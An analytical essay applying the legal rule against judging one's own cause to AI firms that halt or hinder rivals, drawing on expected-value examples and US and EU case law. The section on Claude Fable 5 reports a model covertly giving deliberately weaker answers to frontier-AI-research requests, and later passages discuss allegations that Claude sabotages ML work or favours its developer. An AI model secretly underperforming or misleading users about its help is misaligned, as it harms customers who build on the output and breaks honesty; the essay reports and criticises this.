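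The last column also favours the firm, because it assumes that the firm weighs the world's losses as heavily as its own gain. Such a firm orders a bad halt only when its gain covers the amount by which *C* exceeds *pH*. That amount is the world's loss, so the loss cannot exceed *G*. A firm that cared two and a half times as much about its own money would value its gain of 40 at 100. It would then stop a rival that posed no danger, at a loss to the world of 100.

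The loss from a mistaken estimate of the danger has no such limit. Suppose the true probability is 0.5% and the firm estimates it at 1.5%. It expects the halt to avert a harm of 150, so it would order the halt even if it ignored its own gain. The real expected benefit is 50, against a cost of 100, so the world loses 50, which is more than the firm gains. If the true probability were zero, the world would lose the full 100. A firm that triples every probability and also counts its own gain will stop a rival whenever the true probability is above 0.2%, and just above that threshold the world loses almost 80.

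Madison's remark that interest would bias a man's judgment and perhaps corrupt his integrity fits these two errors fairly well. Corrupted integrity leads a firm to give weight to *G*, and biased judgment leads it to overestimate *p*. How much a commercial stake inflates such estimates is an empirical question. Taft presumed such an effect in *Tumey* without measuring it. The presumption seems at least as reasonable here, because estimating what an unfinished AI system might do leaves more room for judgment, and so for interest, than a liquor trial, where the judge can examine the liquor.

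The same arithmetic supports treating survival separately. Suppose the firm would lose 40 in a backlash if the catastrophe happened, and would gain nothing else from the halt. It then counts the harm as 10,040 instead of 10,000, and its threshold falls only from 1% to 0.996%. If the firm instead gained 40 from any halt, whether or not the danger was real, its threshold would fall by two fifths, to 0.6%. The wish to survive is like the wish to avoid the backlash, because a halt satisfies it only by averting the danger.

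### One rival, every firm, or the firm itself

The halt discussed so far applies to a single rival, the case where the deciding firm's private gain is clearest. That gain is larger when few firms compete for the same customers, because the deciding firm shares the rival's customers with fewer others. OpenAI would have a much stronger stake in a halt at Anthropic than a minor firm that might pick up a few accounts.

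A halt can also apply to every firm, including the one that proposes it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in November Amodei called for a block on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would bind Anthropic too, but a firm may still have a self-interested reason to propose a rule that binds it, because a leader may lose less than its competitors do. If a general halt cost the leader 30 in delayed sales and gave it a secure lead worth 40, its net gain would be 10 and its threshold 0.9%. A follower that lost the same 30 and gained nothing would not support the halt until the probability reached 1.3%.

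Whether the leader keeps its lead depends on the form of the halt. If every firm had to stop training on the same day, they would all keep their places. Under a fixed limit on capability, the leader might lose its lead, because it would reach the limit first and the others could then catch up. Amodei's proposal lets a firm past the limit once its safety has improved enough, which favours whichever firm can show this soonest. Karpf points out that Amodei also wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. When Amodei made an earlier proposal in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. That charge is plausible for some general halts, but critics would have to show how the particular rule favours the firm, whereas the gain from stopping a single close competitor is obvious.

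When a firm halts only its own work, *G* normally changes sign. The firm gives up sales and lets others catch up, so it has an interest in continuing. With a private loss of 40, it would not stop itself until the probability passed 1.4%. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October filing to mean that it would pace only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise does not show that investors reward restraint, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the investment firm Wedbush did not expect Amodei's announcement to change the company's revenue much in the near term, according to EconoTimes.

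A firm that misjudges its own project can do far more damage than one that misjudges a rival's. If it puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, and carries on, the world is 400 worse off, because a halt would have brought a benefit of 500 and a loss of 100. No wrongful halt in the model can lose more than 100. Someone who believes that catastrophe is a serious possibility could fairly argue that a decision-maker biased towards stopping is less dangerous than one biased towards carrying on. That argument would show that the firm under suspicion also has a disqualifying interest, but the rival would still have its own.

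### Sincere belief in the danger

A firm might object that it is not thinking about market share and honestly believes the rival's project could kill people. There is some evidence for this in Amodei's case, since he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because it did not stop him from taking the company public.

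The rule does not require anyone to settle that disagreement, as Lord Cottenham's case showed. This seems to matter in practice, because in the model a sincere firm can do more harm than a cynical one. A sincere firm gives its own gain no weight, so its threshold returns to 1%. If it still mistakes a 0.5% danger for 1.5%, it orders the halt and leaves the world 50 worse off. A cynical firm that estimated the danger correctly and counted its gain of 40 could never leave the world more than 40 worse off.

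A sincere firm can still count its own gain by treating it as a public benefit. A firm that believes in the Race to the Top, for example, may think its own lead is good for everyone. If it values that benefit at 40, it will subtract 40 from the cost of the halt and arrive at 0.6% in good faith. It might be right about the benefit, but its competitors could make the same claim about themselves. The rival's customers and investors would have no more reason to accept the firm's calculation than Hobbes's litigant had to trust an opponent as judge.

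Motives other than money can also distort an estimate of danger. A campaigner who owns no shares but has spent years warning about AI might also judge a 0.5% risk to be 1.5%, and disqualifying firms with a commercial stake would not prevent that error.

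## Deciding a case, bringing one, and refusing to help

The nemo iudex rule applies only to whoever decides a case, so courts hear plaintiffs even though every plaintiff has a stake in winning. The second premise, that the rule covers a decision to halt a rival's AI development, therefore depends on what the firm does. A firm acts as judge if it wrecks the rival's training run, but not if it warns a regulator. Refusing to sell the rival a tool is harder to classify, and in June 2026 Anthropic went further than refusing.

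### Interested witnesses and interested judges

The common law once distrusted interested witnesses almost as much as interested judges. Until the 1840s, English courts would not hear evidence from anyone who stood to gain or lose money from the verdict, which often excluded the people who knew the most. Parliament ended that bar for witnesses in 1843 and for the parties to most civil suits in 1851. Juries now hear such people and allow for their interest. Nobody can do the same with a judge, whose ruling takes effect unless a higher court overturns it.

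A frontier AI firm that fears a competitor's project is in much the same position as those witnesses. Its engineers may have seen the same failure in their own models, and few outsiders would recognise it. A regulator would lose that knowledge if everyone with a commercial interest had to stay silent. So the firm may report the danger, hand over its test results and ask for a halt, provided someone without that commercial interest can examine the request and refuse it.

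The proviso can fail even if the firm only makes requests. Suppose a law obliged a regulator to stop any project that two competitors had certified as dangerous. The competitors would then be making the decision, even though the regulator signed the order.

### Asking a government to stop a competitor

American antitrust law protects such requests even when the motive is openly commercial. This protection, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, began with a case in which eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn Pennsylvanians against long-distance trucking. The firm produced material that appeared to come from independent groups, and the governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute.

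In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. Justice Black thought the disguised publicity fell far short of ethical standards, but he did not think the Sherman Act regulated political campaigns. If the Act stopped people from "taking a public position on matters in which they are financially interested", he wrote, the government would lose a valuable source of information and people would lose the right to petition when it mattered most to them.

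Four years later, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for firms that sold coal to a federal power agency, and small mines said the aim was to drive them out of the market. The Court held that such joint lobbying was lawful "even though intended to eliminate competition".

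There is an exception for sham petitions. In 1972 the Court let a suit proceed against large trucking companies that had allegedly opposed their smaller competitors' licence applications regardless of merit. In 1993 it set out a two-part test for lawsuits. A suit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and the litigant is using the process itself, rather than the outcome, to hurt a competitor.

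By that standard, an AI firm that really wants a regulator to stop its rival is not engaged in a sham, however much it would gain. A firm that filed repeated groundless safety complaints to keep the rival's engineers in hearings might be engaged in one. The Court also remarked in 1972 that misrepresentations tolerated in politics are not immune in adjudication. A firm that exaggerated a danger to Congress would therefore probably keep its immunity, while one that gave false test results to an agency deciding a particular case might not.

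These rulings interpret an antitrust statute and do not mention Bonham. But the Court in *Noerr* relied on a similar distinction, between a restraint that a government imposes and one that private businesses impose by themselves. The protection is therefore weaker for private standard-setting and does not cover an agreement that firms make, without any government act, to slow down.

### Lobbying over chips and distillation

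AI firms have used this freedom most visibly against Chinese competitors. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, days after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for well-enforced controls. Anthropic gains if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips and wants to sell them, has argued against the controls. Both companies have a large financial interest in the export rules, but neither issues them.

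The second campaign concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models whose weights anyone can download, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that people in Washington were seriously discussing action against Chinese developers over distillation.

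Lambert thought Anthropic had not disclosed enough for outsiders to believe its claims fully. He suspects that American firms can't stop the copying completely without making their own models less intelligent. If he is right, the firms are asking the government to spare them a commercial loss. That is legal, but officials should recognise that the request is commercial. He also has little sympathy for the firms if the Chinese developers are simply paying for ordinary use of a product that the terms of service bar them from using.

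The charge of regulatory capture came from the government as well as the press. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempted smaller developers, and that it had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The second point is weaker than it looks, because refusing those sales also keeps Claude away from some of Anthropic's competitors.

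Even if Sacks was right about the motive, wanting a rule that hurts competitors does not make a firm a judge. The problem arises if officials stop forming their own view, for example by copying a firm's proposed threshold without testing it or by not hearing from the companies it would hurt. The firm then in effect decides the outcome in its own interest, even if the official has no stake in it. A firm can't entirely prevent this, but it can publish its evidence so that officials can check it.

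### When the accuser may also be the judge

An agency that took up such a complaint would probably both investigate the project and decide whether to stop it. That looks like the combination of roles Coke objected to when he called the censors judges, ministers and parties, but modern American law usually allows it.

The leading case is *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin, a doctor, performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated him at a closed hearing and then announced a second hearing, at which the same board would decide whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that people who had gathered the evidence could not judge it fairly.

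The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice White started from "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators" and pointed out that judges often issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. Finding enough evidence to bring a charge is different from finding the charge true. A challenger would have to show that the particular circumstances made bias too likely, and one of White's examples was a judge who stood to gain or lose money from the decision. *Withrow* therefore helps a public agency with no financial stake in the outcome, but it would not help an AI firm that investigated its rival, however carefully.

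*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) limits combining the roles of prosecutor and judge even where no money is involved. In the 1980s Philadelphia's district attorney, Ronald Castille, approved a request from one of his prosecutors to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for murder. Williams was sentenced to death. Almost thirty years later a lower court threw out the sentence because the prosecutor had withheld evidence, and the state appealed to a court where Castille was now chief justice. He refused to withdraw, and the court unanimously restored the sentence.

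The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three, even though the state court would have reached the same result without Castille's vote. Justice Kennedy wrote that the risk of bias is too high when a judge previously had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" about the case. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that whether to seek the death penalty in the 1980s was a different question from the one Castille faced as a judge.

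The board in *Withrow* had only found that there was something to investigate, whereas Castille had personally approved seeking the death penalty. An AI regulator could therefore probably test a model and then rule on it, particularly if different people did the two jobs. But if a company's head of safety campaigned for a halt to a competitor's project and later joined the regulator, that person should leave the case to somebody else, even after selling all their shares. *Williams* concerned a criminal prosecution, so a court might be more lenient with an administrative official, though the reason for stepping aside would be much the same.

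### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most powerful class that the general public could use. When a user asked about certain topics in biology or cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. But if a request seemed aimed at developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 itself would give a deliberately weaker reply without the user knowing.

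Anthropic had disclosed this, but in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, where most customers would not look. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reports that the documentation omitted it. In the original paragraph, which Willison (2026) copied before Anthropic replaced it, the company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

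Those percentages are less reassuring than they seem. Very few organisations build frontier models, so a measure that applied to every one of Anthropic's rivals would still affect only a tiny share of its customers.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the company's two reasons for the limits. First, Claude might help other developers more quickly build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company said it was uncertain how severe the risk of faster AI development was. Second, its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. Technical enforcement would avoid helping the firms most willing to break those terms.

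The card also contains a safety argument that does not require Anthropic to judge how careful its rivals are, because it concerns Anthropic's own model. Anthropic considered whether Claude might misbehave while doing research inside another frontier developer, where Anthropic could not monitor it well. It thought this unlikely, and counted the limits as a further protection because they gave such developers less reason to use Fable 5 for important work. But this protection appears in the card as a side benefit of the limits, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for introducing them.

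Criticism began within hours, some of it from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic, the current leader, was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He thought the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal.

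In his longer argument in Interconnects, Lambert described the visible limits on biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but well within Anthropic's rights, and he asked why AI research had not been given visible limits too. He could not accept a model becoming less intelligent without his being told. He took the inconsistency as evidence that the limit on AI research was about keeping Anthropic's lead.

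Anthropic backed down the next day. Its spokesperson apologised and said that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using Claude's programming interface would see a reason for each refusal. The company explained its original choice in a further statement, reproduced by Willison (2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas an invisible one could be narrower and let the company release the model sooner.

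This is a plausible engineering reason for hiding the limits from the people they affect, but it would apply to almost any covert sanction. The apology covered only the secrecy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company kept the restriction and added a national security reason, that Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the whole category. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

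### A supplier choosing its customers

A company may normally choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court recognised this right for a trader with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) adds that refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal even for a company with monopoly power. OpenAI and Google also forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models. On this view, Anthropic did not judge its rivals in June, just as a newspaper does not judge another by declining to share its reporters. A review of the model on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, defends the restriction on similar grounds. It calls the reasons for the restriction "fully legitimate" even if they mix competition with safety, but considers the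 original secrecy a serious mistake.

Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2025 without mentioning danger. Windsurf, a startup, sold a programming tool that ran on a version of Claude by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the startup's access to Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points to Windsurf's competition with Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code, as a second motive. The sale to OpenAI later fell through. Cognition, another startup, announced that access to Claude had returned when it bought Windsurf in July 2025.

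Anthropic made no finding about Windsurf's conduct or safety. It objected to the prospective owner, and dropped the objection when the owner changed. The refusal was hard on Windsurf, which had built a business around a product that a competitor could withdraw, and it may have been bad for competition. But it was a commercial decision, and a court would not ask a supplier to recuse itself from decisions about its own sales.

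The hidden limits on Fable 5 affect the customer differently. A developer who receives an open refusal is roughly where it would have been if Claude did not exist, and can turn to another supplier. A developer who receives a bad answer that looks like a good one may end up worse off, because it pays for the answer, builds on it and then has to find the fault. Hidden interference can therefore slow a rival down, while an open refusal only withholds help. Only the interference clearly fits the definition of a halting decision, which includes deciding that a class of projects must slow down.

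Even an open refusal can leave a customer worse off if it has already built its product on Claude, as happened to Windsurf when it lost its main supplier. The damage depends on how much the customer relies on the supplier and how much notice it gets.

### Power, secrecy and the judgment about others

Market power determines whether a refusal to supply can stop anyone. Brookings cites figures showing that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. Courts rarely treat a 40% share as a monopoly. Brookings thinks developers can usually switch to another American model or a cheap Chinese one, although every large American supplier could in principle enforce the same kind of ban.

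Market share may understate the power of a firm that has just released the best model. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has an advantage for the months after a major release. Fable 5 partly fits this description. On the hardest part of one programming benchmark in Anthropic's system card, it scored 29.3%, while the fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. A rival that lost access to Fable 5 could not buy an equally good model elsewhere, but it could still use Opus 4.8, which did better on this test than OpenAI's model. On another benchmark, all three scored within two percentage points of one another. The visible limits thus took away an advantage that no competitor had a week earlier, and they would not have forced any frontier project to stop.

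Secrecy is a separate problem because it rules out a hearing. A developer who doesn't know that Anthropic has limited its access can't argue that the classification was wrong. Bonham at least knew what the censors accused him of. Ramzanali and Rajan had warned in January that a model supplier could reduce a competitor's service with a hard-to-detect control or cut it off with a "kill switch". When Anthropic made the limits visible, it gave affected customers a reason for each refusal and the chance to complain or leave. They still had no neutral party to complain to, but ordinary customers don't have one either.

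Anthropic's safety reason for the limits was that other developers may lack adequate safeguards, but the limits did not test whether any developer did. They depended on what a request was about, so a developer with better safeguards than Anthropic's would have met the same restriction as a reckless one. This supports the critics' suspicion that competition was part of the motive, as does a heading in the revised card that still calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". It also weakens the claim that Anthropic had tried its rivals and found them guilty, because the company had made a general rule about what its product would do, based on a general worry.

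The firm's treatment of itself is harder to defend. Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, extensively in their daily work. It said that AI was meaningfully accelerating its research, though well short of doubling the pace. If accelerating frontier development is dangerous, Anthropic's use is dangerous too, unless its safeguards are better than other people's. Only Anthropic decided that they were. In that narrow sense it did judge its own cause, and the judgment concerned its own conduct more than its rivals'.

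Howard proposed reversing the exemption. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would not stand still "by definition", as he thought, because another lab could use the top model to build a better one. His plan would narrow the leader's advantage, but it might also speed up the developers Anthropic was worried about. Even so, it shows that Anthropic had an option that did not favour Anthropic, and a firm that claims to act for safety reasons should be able to explain why it rejected such options.

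The visible limits are therefore a supplier's refusal to help. They are self-interested, and a legislature might reasonably restrict them, but they leave a rival free to carry on with other tools. The hidden limits came closer to what the second premise describes, because Anthropic set out to make certain projects go worse while their owners believed they were getting its help. Those limits were small in scale and short-lived, which reduced the harm but did not change the kind of act it was.

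### The allegations of November 2026

The June episode made later accusations easier to believe. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, claimed that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's answer. Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson, said the company did not degrade answers about AI research when serving them to users, but had limited some AI research skills while training its newer model, Fable 5.2.

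Three days after Schirano's post, the developer Astropulse compared an image model trained for 24,000 steps with Claude's help to one trained for only 4,000 steps with help from Google's Gemini Neon. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the same developer had Gemini audit other projects and said that one program ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes. Arbus answered that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that mistakes other AI agents can find are not sabotage. He again called the hidden limits of June a mistake. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, noted that these answers came in an employee's posts and that the company had issued no formal statement.

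The evidence for sabotage is thin. One developer's comparison of two training runs can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes, and a second AI model will often find something to improve in the first one's work. The auditing model also came from a competitor, Google, although Google had no part in the audit. A proper test would repeatedly give Claude equally difficult tasks inside and outside AI research and check whether it makes more errors on the AI research tasks.

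Arbus's denial also leaves open the possibility, which Anthropic raised in June, that a model might undermine another developer's research without anyone having trained it to. Anthropic judged this unlikely for Mythos 5, based partly on what it called "very lightweight assessments". It also noticed that its models tended to view Anthropic more favourably than other frontier developers, though not strongly enough to make them undermine anyone. Ordinary error is still the simpler explanation for the November complaints.

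The limit that Arbus did confirm, on skills that Fable 5.2 acquired in training, is more like a manufacturer's decision about what to make, and it need not single out any customer's requests. It would be even-handed if Anthropic's own researchers had to use the same weakened model, but Howard's objection would also apply to it if they kept a stronger one for themselves.

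## Competitors given public power over competitors

The College of Physicians was a body of London doctors with legal power over other London doctors. Legislatures still create similar bodies, and a government that wanted to slow AI down could similarly let the leading AI firms decide which other firms may train new models. Those firms would be judging their rivals much more literally than a lobbyist or a supplier does. American and European courts have heard several challenges to laws that gave competitors this kind of power, and the challengers have mostly won.

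### Optometrists against optometrists

Alabama's Board of Optometry could suspend or revoke any optometrist's licence. All its members belonged to the Alabama Optometric Association, which admitted only self-employed optometrists. In October 1965 the Association filed charges with the Board against optometrists employed by Lee Optical, claiming that taking a salary from a corporation was unprofessional. Two days later the Board sued Lee Optical in a state court. The Board won in 1971 and then scheduled hearings on the Association's charges.

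The employees went to a federal court, which applied the temptation test from *Tumey* and stopped the hearings. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the Board's members had a disqualifying financial interest. About half of Alabama's optometrists worked for corporations, and if they lost their licences, the independent practitioners on the Board could expect to gain many of their patients.

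The Supreme Court still set the injunction aside and told the lower court to reconsider, because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile ruled that optometrists could work for corporations. The Board had been pursuing its competitors on a mistaken reading of the law that suited its members. A state trial judge, who did not compete for patients, had made the same mistake, so self-interest may not have caused the Board's error.

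*Friedman v. Rogers* (1979) limits the reach of *Gibson*. Texas optometrists were split into a "professional" camp and a "commercial" camp of about equal size. State law reserved four of the six seats on the regulatory board for members of an association that excluded the commercial camp. Rogers, who led that camp and ran more than 100 offices with his associates, challenged the law. The Court unanimously upheld the seat requirement. Commercial optometrists had controlled an earlier board and had tried to repeal its rules of professional conduct, so the legislature could reasonably prefer members who supported the rules they would enforce. Rogers had no right to a board "sympathetic to the commercial practice of optometry", though he would have a right to an impartial hearing if the board brought disciplinary charges against him, which it had not done.

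A federal court in Georgia had already made this distinction in *Wall v. American Optometric*. It refused to stop a board of practising optometrists from writing rules for their profession, but said that anyone the board disciplined under those rules could raise the due process objection. When the board started disciplinary proceedings, the court stopped them.

### Coal producers and Amtrak

The optometry cases suggest that competitors may write general rules so long as they do not judge individuals. An older Supreme Court decision, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), is less permissive. As Judge Brown describes the law in that case in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal, together with more than half of the miners, set wages and hours for every mine. A mine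 that did not comply would lose its customers. A large producer that already paid high wages could therefore impose them on a smaller one that competed on price.

The Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business, rather than to a "presumptively disinterested" official body. The coal companies in *Pennington* only asked an official to set a minimum wage, whereas this law let the big producers set it themselves.

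*Carter Coal* left unclear whether the main fault was that the producers were private or that they were self-interested. The difference became important in a long dispute over Amtrak, the American passenger railway, a for-profit company under government control. Amtrak runs mostly on freight railroads' tracks, and by law its trains have priority. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, including for punctuality. If they could not agree, an arbitrator could decide. Freight railroads that delayed Amtrak's trains risked a federal investigation and penalties payable to Amtrak.

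In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Congress had unlawfully given regulatory power to a private company, Amtrak. The Supreme Court reversed in 2015 because it regarded Amtrak as part of the government. In 2016 Judge Brown held for the appeals court that the law was still invalid, because even a government body may not regulate its competitors if it has an economic interest in the result. Amtrak competed with the freight railroads for the use of track, though not for passengers.

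The government's lawyers pointed to Amtrak's public duties, such as offering cheaper fares to disabled and elderly passengers. Brown replied that ordinary companies also have costly legal duties and still pursue profit. The law directed Amtrak to maximise its revenue, and its officers could earn more in years when it took no federal money. Such a company could "either compete, as market participants, or regulate, as official bodies". A court would probably give the same answer to an AI firm whose charter commits it to the public benefit, as Anthropic's does.

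Brown's opinion rests on fairly little precedent. By Brown's own account, *Carter Coal* was the only case in which the Supreme Court had considered whether a self-interested body may make rules for its competitors. The appeals court had been much more tolerant in a 1979 case about a trade commissioner who had publicly called for limits on children's advertising before helping to write them. It said that only an "unalterably closed mind" would disqualify a rule-maker. Brown distinguished that case because the commissioner had opinions but no money at stake, which seems right. Brown's treatment of *Friedman* is less convincing. Brown wrote that Rogers had objected to the board's composition but had never alleged that its members would act out of self-interest. Yet the members competed with Rogers for patients, which is presumably why he objected.

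Brown also doubted that government oversight could have saved the coal law, but acknowledged in a footnote that two later Supreme Court decisions support the opposite view. In one, from 1940, the Court upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them. Brown thought those decisions did not help Amtrak, because an arbitrator could overrule the federal agency that was supposed to restrain Amtrak.

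When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit with different judges, the majority fixed the scheme by striking out the arbitrator and keeping the rest. *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018) explains that no rule would now take effect "without the approval and permission of a neutral federal agency". Amtrak could still help write the standards, but it could no longer impose them on the freight railroads against the agency's wishes.

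### Dentists against teeth whiteners

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board are practising dentists elected by the state's other dentists. Dentists there began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, people without a dental licence were offering the same service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

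Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also suggested that malls consider expelling the kiosks. The state's dental law did not mention whitening. The board's chief operations officer said that it was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists, according to the opinion, which FindLaw reprints. The non-dentists stopped whitening teeth in the state.

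The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with unfair competition. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law does not restrict state policy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Its ruling covers regulators on which active market participants, meaning people who compete in the trade they regulate, hold a controlling number of seats. Such a regulator is immune from antitrust law only when it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it.

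Active supervision means that someone outside the market examines the substance of each anticompetitive decision and can veto or change it. A supervisor who has this power but doesn't use it does not count, because the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. North Carolina had not supervised the board's letters. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent commission would have reviewed, or asked a court for an injunction. It sent letters instead, and the Court thought state officials might not have known that the board considered teeth whitening to be dentistry.

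Justice Kennedy was concerned with a "structural risk" that competitors would confuse their own interests with the state's policy, and he wrote that the ruling did not question anyone's good faith. He thought a profession's ethical standards can blend with its members' commercial motives until even the members struggle to tell them apart. An AI firm that sincerely regards its own lead as good for the world is open to the same confusion.

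Justice Alito, dissenting with Justices Scalia and Thomas, found the new test vague. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority, whether dentists who stopped practising during their term but expected to return were still active, and whether orthodontists who did not whiten teeth would count. A regulator of AI would face similar questions about an engineer on leave from a frontier firm who still held its shares, or an executive from a company that only sold chips. The majority did not answer such questions, though the engineer's shares would be a financial interest under the rules for judges.

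### Telephones and motorcycle races

European courts reached a similar result through the European treaties' competition rules. In *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991), RTT had a monopoly over Belgium's public telephone network and also sold telephones. Belgian law let RTT decide which telephones from other suppliers people could connect to the network. GB-Inno-BM, a retail chain, sold cheaper telephones that RTT had not approved, and RTT sued to make it tell customers that they were unapproved.

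The European Court of Justice held that a member state may not give a company the power to set standards for its competitors' equipment and check whether the equipment meets them. An independent body had to do that work. RTT, the company with the telephone network monopoly in the case, argued that nobody had shown it had abused the power, for instance by approving equipment unfairly. The court thought this irrelevant, because the law itself extended RTT's monopoly from the network into the market for telephones.

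*MOTOE* (2008) concerned motorcycle racing in Greece. Anyone who wanted to hold a race on public roads or land needed a permit, and the authorities could not grant one without the consent of ELPA, a national motoring club. ELPA organised races too, and made sponsorship and advertising deals for them. MOTOE, a non-profit association, applied in 2000 to hold its own competitions. ELPA did not consent, MOTOE got no permit, and it sued the Greek state for compensation. The Court of Justice held that Greece could not give ELPA this power without restrictions, obligations and review. Once again it did not require proof of actual abuse. It also held that a body may be subject to competition law even if it does not seek profit, which could matter for an AI firm under a charity's control. (Private associations and sports bodies can also exclude rivals without any such grant of power from a state.)

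### Due process and competition law

None of these decisions required proof that the competitors had acted in bad faith. The judges objected to the position a law had put the competitors in, and were generally willing to let them keep some role if a disinterested official made the final decision. But the American due process cases and the competition cases protect different things and have different consequences.

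Due process protects the person a decision affects, while competition law mainly protects the market. The salaried optometrists in Alabama could object to their judges whether or not patients would have paid more for glasses, and Congress cannot cure a due process violation by passing another statute. In the dental board's case, even without immunity, the Trade Commission had to show that the board's letters restrained trade unreasonably. It rejected the board's safety defence after finding plenty of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. If whitening had been dangerous, the board might have had a better case even without supervision.

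American competition law is also easier for a legislature to avoid than European Union law. A state can regain immunity by supervising its board, and Congress can exempt an industry from the antitrust statutes. It could do so for AI safety, but that would not remove a due process objection. The parliament of an EU member state, by contrast, cannot override the treaties by an ordinary law.

### A veto over other firms' training runs

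Suppose Congress barred anyone from starting a training run above a certain size without approval from a panel drawn from the five leading AI firms. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers a simpler case in which Congress lets one carmaker regulate two others, and that carmaker uses the power to make them supply it on favourable terms. The post concludes that existing precedent would not allow this. It adds that when Justice Kennedy asked essentially the same question during the Amtrak case, the government seemed to accept that such a transfer of power would be a problem.

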